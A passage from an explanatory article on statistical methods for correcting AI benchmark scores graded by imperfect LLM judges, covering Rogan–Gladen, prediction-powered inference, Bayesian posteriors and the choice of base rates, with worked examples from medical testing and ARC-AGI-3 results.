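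These intervals were between 17.8 and 26.7 points wide. They reflect the real uncertainty, but are often too wide to tell two similar models apart. The test was also fairly easy for the method, because each calibration set was a random sample of the same votes, so the judge's error rates were unlikely to differ much between calibration and test.

### When direct grading needs fewer labels

Anyone with a budget for human labels could use them to grade the model directly, without a detector. In the simulation above, 200 direct labels would give a standard error of 3.5 points at θ = 50%, compared with 5.2 for the corrected judge score on 1,000 answers.

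Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives the more accurate estimate, assuming a judge that has equal sensitivity and specificity and can grade unlimited answers for free. Both rates must be above about 85%, and even then the correction is more accurate only for middling values of θ. When both rates are 90%, θ must be between about 17% and 83%.

Current models often fall short of this. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. For each pair, they compared the number of labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed to grade the other model directly to the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The comparison favours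 the judges because it assumes unlimited free verdicts, the best possible split of the labels, and no effort to find enough successes and failures.

The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where grading directly would take 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. As with the judges of student feedback, high accuracy means little here, because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of these questions correctly and accepting every answer would have been right nearly as often. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge had a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402.

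Choi and colleagues also include the price of running the judge. For the six favourable pairs, the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than a threshold that ranges from about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

The correction therefore makes most sense when the calibration labels already exist. One labeled set can serve for many later tests, provided that the error rates carry over from one model to the next. If the 200 labels in the running example came instead from a new random sample of the model's own attempts, they would estimate θ directly with a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 9.0 for the corrected 40-task score.

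### Prediction-powered inference and joint maximum likelihood

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to estimate φ and α. If the calibration set is a random sample of the model's attempts, the labels also give a direct estimate of the model's success rate, which the formula does not use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimator with methods that use both kinds of information.

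One of these, prediction-powered inference, subtracts from the raw score the amount by which the detector overstated success on the calibration set. Suppose an evaluator labels a random 200 of the model's other attempts and finds that 47 succeeded, while the detector passed 60. The detector overstated success by 13 in 200, or 6.5 percentage points, so the corrected score for the 40 tasks is 30% − 6.5% = 23.5%. The method needs no separate estimates of φ and α. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight on the detector's verdicts, so that if the detector is useless, the estimate relies on the human labels.

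Joint maximum likelihood treats θ, φ and α as three unknowns and looks for the combination that makes all the labels and verdicts together most probable. With pass/fail verdicts, this comes down to the scaling-up used for the heart scan. Suppose that 45 of the 60 passes in the calibration set were real, and that 2 of the 140 fails were really successes. The detector passed 30% of all attempts, so

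θ̂ = 0.30 × 45/60 + 0.70 × 2/140 = 0.225 + 0.010 = 23.5%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, joint maximum likelihood and the best-tuned PPI++ are equally precise, and that no other well-behaved method is more precise under the same assumptions. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is less precise than these two, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise still unless the detector is perfect.

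This ranking depends on drawing the calibration set at random from the same population as the test set. The 100 successes and 100 failures in the running example are not a random sample, because the evaluator fixed the proportions. The detector passed 105 of those 200 cases, so it overstated success by 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract this and give 27.5%, which is too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 23.5%, because it requires only that φ and α are the same in the calibration and test sets.

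Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by fixing the true success rate at 50% in the test set and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. So the two papers don't really contradict each other, because the better method depends on where the labels come from.

When the labels do come from a random sample, PPI++ can have a large advantage over Rogan–Gladen. In simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary prediction-powered inference. With a weak judge, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased when only 20 answers had labels, because the formula divides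 by the difference between the estimates of φ and α, which can be small by chance with so few labels.

They also used Chatbot Arena votes, this time on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and a random 10% served as the calibration set. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

- 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, which is close to saying nothing
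- 35 to 44 points for ordinary prediction-powered inference
- 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and joint maximum likelihood.

The last figures look good only by comparison. The usual formula gives 90% intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set alone, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing. That isn't surprising, because the judges were weak, with φ − α between 0.14 and 0.46. Even for the best of them, large-sample theory predicts an interval only about 10% narrower than the one from human votes alone. The experiment is good evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge and a few dozen labels, but it doesn't show that such a judge is worth using at all.

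Chen and colleagues write in the ICML lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that calibrating on human labels is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

With few labels, joint maximum likelihood can give implausible values of φ and α. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen and colleagues try to prevent this by bounding the error rates, a method they call constrained maximum likelihood. To set the bounds, they start with a flat prior on each error rate, update it on the labels, and take the range that holds the middle 75% of the posterior probability. They then maximize the likelihood with both rates confined to their ranges. The ranges are wide when there are few labels and narrow as more are added.

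Their paper treats failure, rather than success, as the positive class. Its true-positive rate is therefore the share of true failures that the judge flags, or 1 − α in the notation used here. Its false-positive rate is the share of true successes that the judge wrongly flags, or 1 − φ.

The method assumes that the calibration set is random and that the bounds contain the true error rates, or nearly do. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes both rates at single values. This always improves on ordinary joint maximum likelihood if the values are right and the judge is informative. Wrong values cause a bias that more data can't remove. Slightly wrong values can still help when there are few labels, because they make the estimate vary less, but with enough data the unconstrained method becomes more accurate. For a model that rarely fails, an error in φ does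 more harm than an equal error in α.

They tested the method on two collections of real text with human labels, estimating how often a small classifier of toxic comments was wrong in one and how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers in the other. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, the constraint reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in both, a modest gain that makes the typical error about 5% smaller. A version that groups the cases by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates to each group did better. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% for the toxic comments and, when labels were scarce, by more than 30% for the unsafe answers, which makes the typical error there about 16% smaller.

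So most of the improvement seems to come from letting the error rates differ between easy and hard cases, rather than from the bounds. A 75% range misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so both ranges contain their true values only a little more than half the time. The misses are usually small, which is presumably why the biases in the experiments were small too. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed values, not ranges, and that it doesn't account for using the same labels both to set the bounds and in the likelihood.

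## Computing the posterior expectation of a model's capability

The corrected score of 23.5% for the 40 tasks leaves out the base rate. The posterior expectation includes it, and the calculation fits in a small spreadsheet:

1. List the capabilities θ that the model might have.
2. Give each one its base rate, so that the base rates add up to 1.
3. For each θ, work out the chance that the detector passes an attempt, p = α + (φ − α)θ.
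4. Multiply each base rate by the likelihood of the count, which is proportional to pᶜ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᶜ.
5. Divide each product by the sum of all the products. The results are the posterior probabilities.
6. Multiply each θ by its posterior probability and add up.

The base rates come in at step 2 and the detector's errors at step 3.

### The 40 tasks by hand

Suppose that a model of this kind has a capability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, with base rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average before the test is 13%. With φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, the chance of a pass is 0.10 + 0.85θ, and the rest of the calculation looks like this:

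| Capability θ | Base rate | Chance of a pass | Probability of 12 passes in 40 | Base rate × probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 14.25% | 0.0053 | 0.0021 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 18.5% | 0.0292 | 0.0088 | 22.8% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 27% | 0.1249 | 0.0250 | 64.9% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 44% | 0.0262 | 0.0026 | 6.8% |

The products add up to 0.0385, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The posterior expectation is

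0.055 × 5% + 0.228 × 10% + 0.649 × 20% + 0.068 × 40% = 18.3%.

The raw score was 30% and the maximum-likelihood estimate was 23.5%. Observing 12 passes in 40 verdicts raised the expected capability from 13%, but not all the way to 23.5%, because 40 noisy verdicts are weak evidence. A capability of 5% was twice as probable as one of 20% under the prior, but it is far less probable under the posterior because 12 passes are about 24 times as likely at 20% as at 5%.

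The posterior probabilities are useful in themselves. The probability that the model could solve at least a fifth of such tasks was 30% before the test and is about 72% after it.

An evaluator who used the same base rates but assumed the detector makes no errors, setting p = θ in step 3, would get 27.8%. So a sensible prior removes only a small part of the detector's bias.

### A larger test and a finer grid

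Now suppose the test has 400 tasks and the detector passes 120, which is again 30%. With the same four capabilities, 20% gets more than 99.999% of the posterior probability, and the posterior expectation is 20.0%. The posterior is this concentrated because the list has only four capabilities. The capability that fits best is 23.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, but it isn't on the list. Leaving a value off the list gives it a base rate of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero however much data we collect.

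A finer list fixes this. Let θ run from 0% to 100% in steps of one point, with base rates proportional to

θ^0.3 × (1 − θ)^7.7.

These base rates also average 13%, and they are about as spread out as the four original ones (a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 10.5). The six steps are the same, with more rows.

| Estimate | 12 passes in 40 | 120 passes in 400 |
|---|---|---|
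| Raw score | 30% | 30% |
| Maximum likelihood | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Posterior expectation, four capabilities | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Posterior expectation, fine grid | 19.6% | 23.0% |

On the fine grid, the base rates lower the estimate by 3.9 points with 40 tasks but by only 0.5 points with 400. The posterior standard deviation falls from 7.1 points to 2.6. Multiplying the number of tasks by ten at the same raw score raises the likelihood to the tenth power but leaves the base rates unchanged. At 400 tasks, an evaluator with a good and well-measured detector could report the maximum-likelihood estimate instead of the posterior expectation and lose very little accuracy.

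### A continuous prior

The fine grid's base rates follow a Beta(1.3, 8.7) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for an unknown proportion θ. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b).

With a perfect detector, a Beta prior makes the grid unnecessary. The posterior is Beta(a + c, b + N − c), so the posterior expectation is

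(a + c) / (a + b + N).

The prior has the same effect as a + b earlier tasks, graded without error, of which the model solved a. Here a + b = 10 and a = 1.3, so if the model truly solved 12 of 40 tasks, the posterior expectation would be (1.3 + 12)/(10 + 40) = 13.3/50, or 26.6%.

An imperfect detector spoils this neat result, because the likelihood depends on p instead of θ. The posterior is then proportional to

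θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) × pᶜ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᶜ,

which is not a Beta distribution unless φ = 1 and α = 0. A fine grid still gives the answer to any accuracy that an evaluator is likely to want.

With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior has an exact formula, which *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) derives for medical testing. The posterior for p is Beta(c + 1, N − c + 1), cut off below α and above φ, and rescaling p gives the posterior for θ. For the 40 tasks, the posterior expectation is 24.7%, slightly above the maximum-likelihood estimate. As with the particle counter, a flat prior does not supply the missing base rate.

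### When the error rates are uncertain too

So far we have treated φ and α as exact, but we estimated them from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) treats the error rates as unknown too and gives them priors. Its model has three binomial counts: the positive results in the survey, the positive results among people known to have the disease, and the negative results among people known not to have it. The three unknown rates (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity) start with flat priors.

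In the running example, 95 passes among 100 true successes turn a flat prior for φ into Beta(96, 6), which has a mean of 94.1%. Ten passes among 100 true failures turn a flat prior for α into Beta(11, 91), which has a mean of 10.8%. The grid now has a row for every combination of θ, φ and α, but the steps are otherwise the same, and the last still averages θ over all the rows. Statistical models with more parameters would need too many rows, so Gelman and Carpenter use the programming language Stan to draw random samples from the posterior.

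With the four original capabilities, the posterior expectation falls from 18.3% to 16.8%. About half of the drop comes from the flat priors, which shift the average error rates a little. The rest comes from averaging over the possible error rates. The base rates make a weak model probable, and a weak model is more likely to get 12 passes if the detector is more lenient than it seemed in calibration. So the test result is also evidence about the detector, and raises the expected α from 10.8% to 11.8%.

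Baxter's algorithm leaves out this last effect. It draws values of φ and α from their calibration distributions, computes a full posterior for θ from each pair, and weights all pairs equally, even those that make the observed count improbable. That would give 17.8% here. The difference is small, but it grows when the calibration set is small or the count is surprising.

Adding tasks also no longer makes the base rate irrelevant. With 200 labels, the corrected score remains uncertain by about 2.8 points even if the test is unlimited. By a rough calculation, the Beta(1.3, 8.7) prior would therefore keep about 7% of the weight however many tasks the evaluator added.

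### Why the estimate stays between 0 and 1

The Rogan–Gladen formula gave −2.9% for 3 passes in 40, and the maximum-likelihood estimate was 0. With the same error rates and the Beta(1.3, 8.7) prior, the posterior expectation is 4.4%. It can't be negative because it is an average of the capabilities on the grid, which all lie between 0 and 1.

When the error rates are uncertain, the posterior expectation differs from the average of Rogan–Gladen estimates over many draws of φ and α. For each pair of error rates, the Bayesian method computes how probable the observed count would be at each possible capability θ. If α is above the raw score, low capabilities make the count most probable, and the pair contributes an average slightly above 0. The Rogan–Gladen formula solves for θ directly, so it would give a negative estimate for that pair. With 3 passes, this would happen for more than 85% of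 the pairs, because most plausible values of α are above the raw score of 7.5%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists truncating estimates and intervals this way as a known weakness of the traditional methods, along with intervals that contain the true value too rarely.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

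Gelman and Carpenter wrote their paper in response to a dispute about how far the coronavirus had spread in early 2020. Bendavid and colleagues had tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for differences between their sample and the county, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. That many infections was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases and implied a much lower death rate than other studies had found.

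The number of true positives among the 50 depended almost entirely on the test's false-positive rate. In earlier trials, the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 people known to be uninfected, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false. At a rate of 1.5%, all 50 could be false, and a test with that rate would still flag two or fewer of 401 uninfected people about 6% of the time.

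Before any adjustment for who was in the sample, Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for the infection rate runs from 0 to 1.8%. They say the data fit both a near-zero rate and the original claims, so the study provides little evidence about the number of infections. They also cite a separate non-Bayesian analysis by Will Fithian that came to the same basic conclusion, so the problem isn't specific to Bayesian statistics.

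Baxter's analysis of the same survey shows how misleading the approximate margin of error can be. He first used the delta method, which treats the correction as nearly linear around the estimate. The variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen estimate in the previous section also comes from this method. After adjusting for the county's population, he got 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 3.9%. He then averaged over the uncertain error rates with flat priors and got 1.9%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.5%.

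Baxter thought a flat prior on the false-positive rate was too cautious, since it makes a test that flags half of all healthy people as plausible as one that flags 1%. Using a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, he got 2.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.6%. The priors on the error rates therefore also need thought, especially when the true rate is low.

Pooling calibration data from different studies requires a prior on how much the error rates vary between them. A revised version of the survey listed 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity, and the results differed too much for a single pair of error rates to fit them all. Gelman and Carpenter let the rates vary from study to study and estimated how much they varied. With a weak prior on that variation, the upper end of the interval for the infection rate rose to 16%, even though only 1.5% of the tests were positive,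 because three sensitivity studies were too few to rule out that the test had missed nearly every infection in this survey. A stronger prior, under which sensitivity would typically differ by only a few percentage points between studies, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

They see this dependence on priors as unavoidable with so little calibration data. Assuming that the error rates never vary, as Bendavid and colleagues did in their revision, is also a prior, and a very strong one. Their argument seems logically right to me, but it means that the interval from 0.1% to 2.1% is only as reliable as the judgement used to choose the priors.

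### How many of these 40 tasks did the model solve?

To estimate n, the number of these 40 tasks that the model solved, suppose first that the evaluator knows θ to be 20%. Bayes' theorem then applies to each attempt separately:

P(success | pass) = 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.19/0.27 = 0.70

P(success | fail) = 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.01/0.73 = 0.014

The expected number of solved tasks is therefore

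12 × 0.704 + 28 × 0.0137 = 8.4 + 0.4 = 8.8,

with a standard deviation of about 1.7. This is 22% of the tasks, slightly more than the 20% that the model solves in general. The detector would pass 10.8 attempts on average, so 12 passes suggest that the model had a slightly lucky run.

If θ is uncertain, the evaluator does this calculation for each capability and averages the results, using the posterior probabilities as weights. For the four original capabilities, the expected numbers of solved tasks are 4.1, 6.3, 8.8 and 11.4, and the weighted average is 8.2.

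With a Beta prior and known error rates, a simple formula links the expected number of solved tasks to the posterior expectation of θ. If the evaluator knew n, the detector's verdicts would add nothing about θ, and the perfect-detector formula would apply with n in place of c. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

E[θ | c] = (a + E[n | c]) / (a + b + N).

For the Beta(1.3, 8.7) prior, the expected number of solved tasks is 8.5, and (1.3 + 8.5)/50 gives the 19.6% in the table above. The calculation in effect replaces the 12 passes with 8.5 expected solved tasks, then pools them with the prior's 10 imaginary tasks.

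### Several verdicts on the same attempt

The same reasoning applies when an attempt gets more than one verdict. Suppose that two judges, each with φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, grade an attempt by a model with θ = 20%, and that their errors are independent. If both pass it, the probability of a true success is 96%. If they disagree, the probability is 12%, which is below the base rate, whereas averaging the two verdicts would give 50%. The probability falls because these judges fail 5% of true successes but pass 10% of failures, so a fail is stronger evidence than a pass.

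*Reconciling Binary Replicates* (Royer-Carenzi, Lorenzo and Pudlo, 2025) studies this problem for repeated medical tests. It proves that the posterior expectation of the disease rate has the smallest possible mean squared error, averaged over the prior. Another estimator can have lower error for some true rates, but only if it has higher error for others. In the paper's simulations, which used a fixed true rate, maximum likelihood with a mild penalty on extreme error rates came slightly closer to the true rate than the posterior expectation did.

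The guarantee depends on the quality of the prior. An example with 50 dental patients shows this. Their true status was known, and each had between one and six test results. The test gave false positives 19% of the time and missed infections 34% of the time. With a weak prior on the error rates, the Bayesian method correctly cleared 13 of the 21 healthy patients. With a deliberately bad prior, Beta(50, 50), which is like having seen 100 labelled cases in which the test was wrong half the time, it cleared only one healthy patient and gave almost no information about how common infection was.

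*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability that an AI model's answer is correct from the votes of many judges and scoring models. The base rate comes from labels on about 1% of the test set, often only five to ten questions. The method is meant to pick the best of many answers, and it improved on taking the first answer by an average of 14.5% for 70-billion-parameter models. The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, several passing votes are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

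### A Bayesian model of AI judges

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, fit a model of this kind to AI judges and simpler automatic graders. They wanted to know the judges' error rates, not the capability of the models that gave the answers. For each answer i and judge j, the probability of a pass is

θᵢφⱼ + (1 − θᵢ)αⱼ,

where θᵢ is the probability that this particular answer is correct. This is the expected-score equation again, applied to one answer at a time.

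The judges' sensitivities and specificities have flat priors. Each θᵢ has a Beta prior that starts at Beta(0.5, 0.5), and each human label adds one to one of its two parameters. A single "correct" label gives Beta(1.5, 0.5), which has a mean of 75%, so the model allows for mistakes by the human grader, whereas the calculations above treat the labels as exact. *BayesJudge* (2026) also allows for human error in comparisons between two answers, by giving each human rater a separate table of error rates.

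Four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen, answered 300 factual questions. One researcher labelled every answer, and a second labelled two sets of 100. The automatic graders ranged from exact text matching to GPT-5.4-mini.

The posterior distributions separated good graders from bad ones with only 100 labelled answers per model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, for example, exact matching did badly, while GPT-5.4-mini and Llama itself did well. The ranking of graders varied between models and datasets, so Ilia and Aziz advise against reusing a grader from published work without checking it again. Of 61 papers that used automatic grading to evaluate measures of a model's confidence, only 14 had compared the grader with human labels.

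Ilia and Aziz then used the graders for the same purpose. A good confidence measure gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. On the trivia questions, the best measure for Llama-3.1-8B ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time according to the human labels. When labels from the better automatic graders replaced the human ones, that figure fell by 11 points on average, while the worst measure's fell by only 7. Graders with similar overall accuracy could also rank the measures quite differently, because they made mistakes on different answers.

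This matters for the 40 tasks because the calculation gives every pass the same 70% chance of being a real success. If the detector makes most of its mistakes on a recognisable kind of answer, that figure can be right on average but wrong for almost every individual pass. The estimate of θ is less affected because it depends only on the detector's average error rates among successes and among failures. This assumes that the calibration set has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the test.

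## Choosing the base rate

The example in the last section used made-up base rates. A real evaluator has to estimate them, usually from a reference class, which is a group of models or tasks that seem comparable to the one being tested.

### Where a base rate can come from

The most direct source for the base rate is earlier models' results on the same benchmark, since the tasks and the detector are the same. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) suggests using more closely related models: an older version of the same model, the full model when testing a compressed copy, or the base model when testing a fine-tuned one. It demonstrates the benefit with simulated coins and leaves a full study of such priors to later work. The weakness of using predecessors is that newer models tend to be better.

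Results from earlier models can also show how hard each question is. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, put 50 questions to six OpenAI models, ten times each. The models' success rates ranged from 14% to 82% and divided the scale into seven intervals. A new model's right and wrong answers then give the probability that it belongs in each interval. This method distinguished two models that both scored 65% on 20 questions, because they got different questions right. With 20 questions, the most likely interval had a probability of at least 65%, but with 10 or fewer, the placement was ambiguous.

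Another source is the same model's results on related benchmarks. These are up to date, but skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a single statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 9 benchmarks. The statistical model includes a separate term for how each AI model's performance depends on the benchmark, because that dependence can change rankings even when the AI models' averages stay the same.

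A prior can mislead even when it comes from results on the same questions. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on four sets of 30 maths competition problems and tested how well one run per problem could reproduce the ranking from 80 runs. The prior was one extra run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. It reduced the variance of the single-run results by 16% to 52% and gave the best agreement of any method on three of the four sets, but it didn't help on the hardest set. Across the four sets combined, it lowered the agreement with the 80-run ranking from 0.865 to 0.786, where 1 means the same order. The prior biases the ranking when models do relatively better or worse under greedy decoding than under the random sampling used in the test.

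Fitting a trend to past scores accounts for their age, but the prediction then depends on the choice of curve. Expert forecasts can include information missing from past scores, such as a new training method, but a forecast can be roughly right and still much too confident. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found this with language models as the experts, supplying priors for small regression problems. With 20 data points, four kinds of elicited prior gave more accurate coefficients than a flat prior, but their intervals contained the true coefficient only 33% to 64% of the time, compared with 89% for the flat prior. With 50 data points, none of the four was more accurate than the flat prior.

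Finally, an evaluator can use a weak prior. A flat prior on θ leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an expected success rate of (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials, as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. A model that fails all 40 tasks gets an estimate of 1/42, or 2.4%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) warn in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the imaginary success makes such estimates too high when there is good reason to think that success is rare.

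Other weak priors have the same problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The tool's default prior for a benchmark's typical success rate θ is normal on the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This puts 95% of the probability between about 5% and 95%. It gives only about a one-in-900 chance of a rate below 1%, which is a strong assumption for a benchmark that current models almost always fail.

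### Estimating the base rate from a group of scores

Suppose that comparable models average 20% on a benchmark and that their true capabilities have a standard deviation, τ, of 10 points. A new model scores 33%, with a measurement error, σ, of 8.3 points, about what a perfect detector would give with 32 tasks. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the posterior expectation is a weighted average of the score and the group mean. The weight on the score is

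τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 100/(100 + 68.9) = 0.59,

so the estimate is

0.59 × 33% + 0.41 × 20% = 27.7%.

If the measurement error were 2 points, the estimate would be 32.5%, and if the spread between models were only 3 points, it would be 21.5%. If the detector makes errors, the formula should use the corrected score, and σ should be that score's full standard error, including the uncertainty from the calibration labels.

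Empirical Bayes estimates the group mean and τ from the scores themselves. Scores vary more than true capabilities do, because measurement error adds its own variance. If the group's scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, then

τ² = 13² − 8.3² ≈ 100,

which gives back the spread of 10 points. This needs no outside information about the models, and the data are often already there. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has to choose among eight models using only 30 test items. The eight scores could supply the base rate for each model.

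It's easy to underestimate σ, because similar tasks don't provide independent evidence. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, current methods can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the factor were 3 here, σ² would triple and the estimate would fall from 27.7% to 24.2%. In that paper, grouping similar prompts and pooling between the groups reduced the average error of the estimates by 4% to 73%.

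In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate a model's accuracy on each topic in a benchmark, replacing the group mean with a prediction from other topics and models. They drew small samples from large question sets 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the whole set. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with plain topic averages, and the intervals were about 20% narrower. Most intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, though the target was 95%. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, where topics typically have many questions, the squared error was higher than with plain averages (0.0016 compared with 0.0010).

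A hierarchical model also treats the group mean and τ as unknown, with their own priors. Each estimate then depends partly on the others, which statisticians call partial pooling, and the result reflects uncertainty about the base rate. Robot B in the particle-counter problem pooled its two counts for a similar reason. Pilditch's tool pools the items within a benchmark. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points.

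Evaluators can also test whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks. The researchers chose a pooled model by comparing how well each one predicted observations left out of the fit.

### When the base rate is out of date

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the scores, there is no reason to expect one model to do better than another. That assumption can be badly wrong for a new model in a fast-moving field.

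ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. When it was released in March 2026, four leading models scored 0.50%, 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two later models scored in the same range, at 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% in the official test, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for that model in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the minimal software interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

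These scores measure how many actions a model needs compared with a human, rather than its pass rate. The ratio is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a human to finish a level gets a quarter of the credit. To see how an old prior affects a count, we can imagine a pass/fail benchmark with a perfect detector, on which capability rose just as quickly.

The four March scores average 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. An evaluator who takes those figures at face value gets a Beta(2.7, 897.3) prior, which counts for as much as 900 earlier tasks. If a new model solves 12 of 40 tasks in July, the posterior expectation is

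(2.7 + 12)/(900 + 40) = 1.6%.

The model solved 30% of the tasks, but the prior pulled the estimate almost all the way back to the March figure. With 120 successes in 400 tasks the estimate would be 9.4%, and with 1,200 in 4,000 it would be 24.5%. Test results outweigh a bad prior once the test has more tasks than the imaginary ones the prior represents. That takes a very large test here, because four similar scores made the prior look so precise. If the evaluator kept the prior's mean of 0.3% but counted it as only 100 tasks, the estimates for the original test and the two larger ones would be 8.8%, 24.1% and 29.3%.

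The quality of the detector matters too. Suppose the only question is whether the new model's capability is 0.3% or 30%:

- With a perfect detector, 12 passes in 40 favour 30% by more than 10¹⁹ to 1.
- With φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, a model at 30% gets about 14 passes, which favour 30% by about 6,600 to 1.
- With φ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, it gets about 19 passes, which favour 30% by only about 14 to 1.

The last result would not convince someone who thought such a jump had a 1% chance. Ten times as many tasks would raise the 14 to 1 to about a trillion to one, if the evaluator has the error rates right.

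A fitted trend wouldn't have predicted the jump, because scores hadn't risen before GPT-5.6 Sol. After July, the prediction depended on which curve was fitted. A straight line through the best March and July scores gives about 40% for early September, while a straight line through their log-odds gives about 66%. The second is close to the actual 62.7%, but a curve fitted to only two points could easily be this close by luck.

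ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, did not foresee the result either. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it says it had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, even where AI solved the games. But with its provider's memory features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If so, a model's score on a game can jump suddenly from almost no credit to nearly full credit, and a run of near-zero scores gives little warning of the jump.

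### Comparing the count with the prior's prediction

A prior for θ implies a prediction for the count, so an evaluator can check the prior by comparing that prediction with the observed count. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. Under the March prior, the expected number of successes in 40 tasks is 0.12, and the chance of two or more is less than 1%. The probability of the observed 12 is below one in a trillion, so something must be wrong.

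The prediction has to include the detector's errors. With φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, the March prior predicts about 4.1 passes, nearly all of them false, and the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 2,000. With the same detector, the smooth Beta(1.3, 8.7) prior from the last section predicts about 8.4 passes, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Twelve passes would be unremarkable under that prior, so there's no reason to change it.

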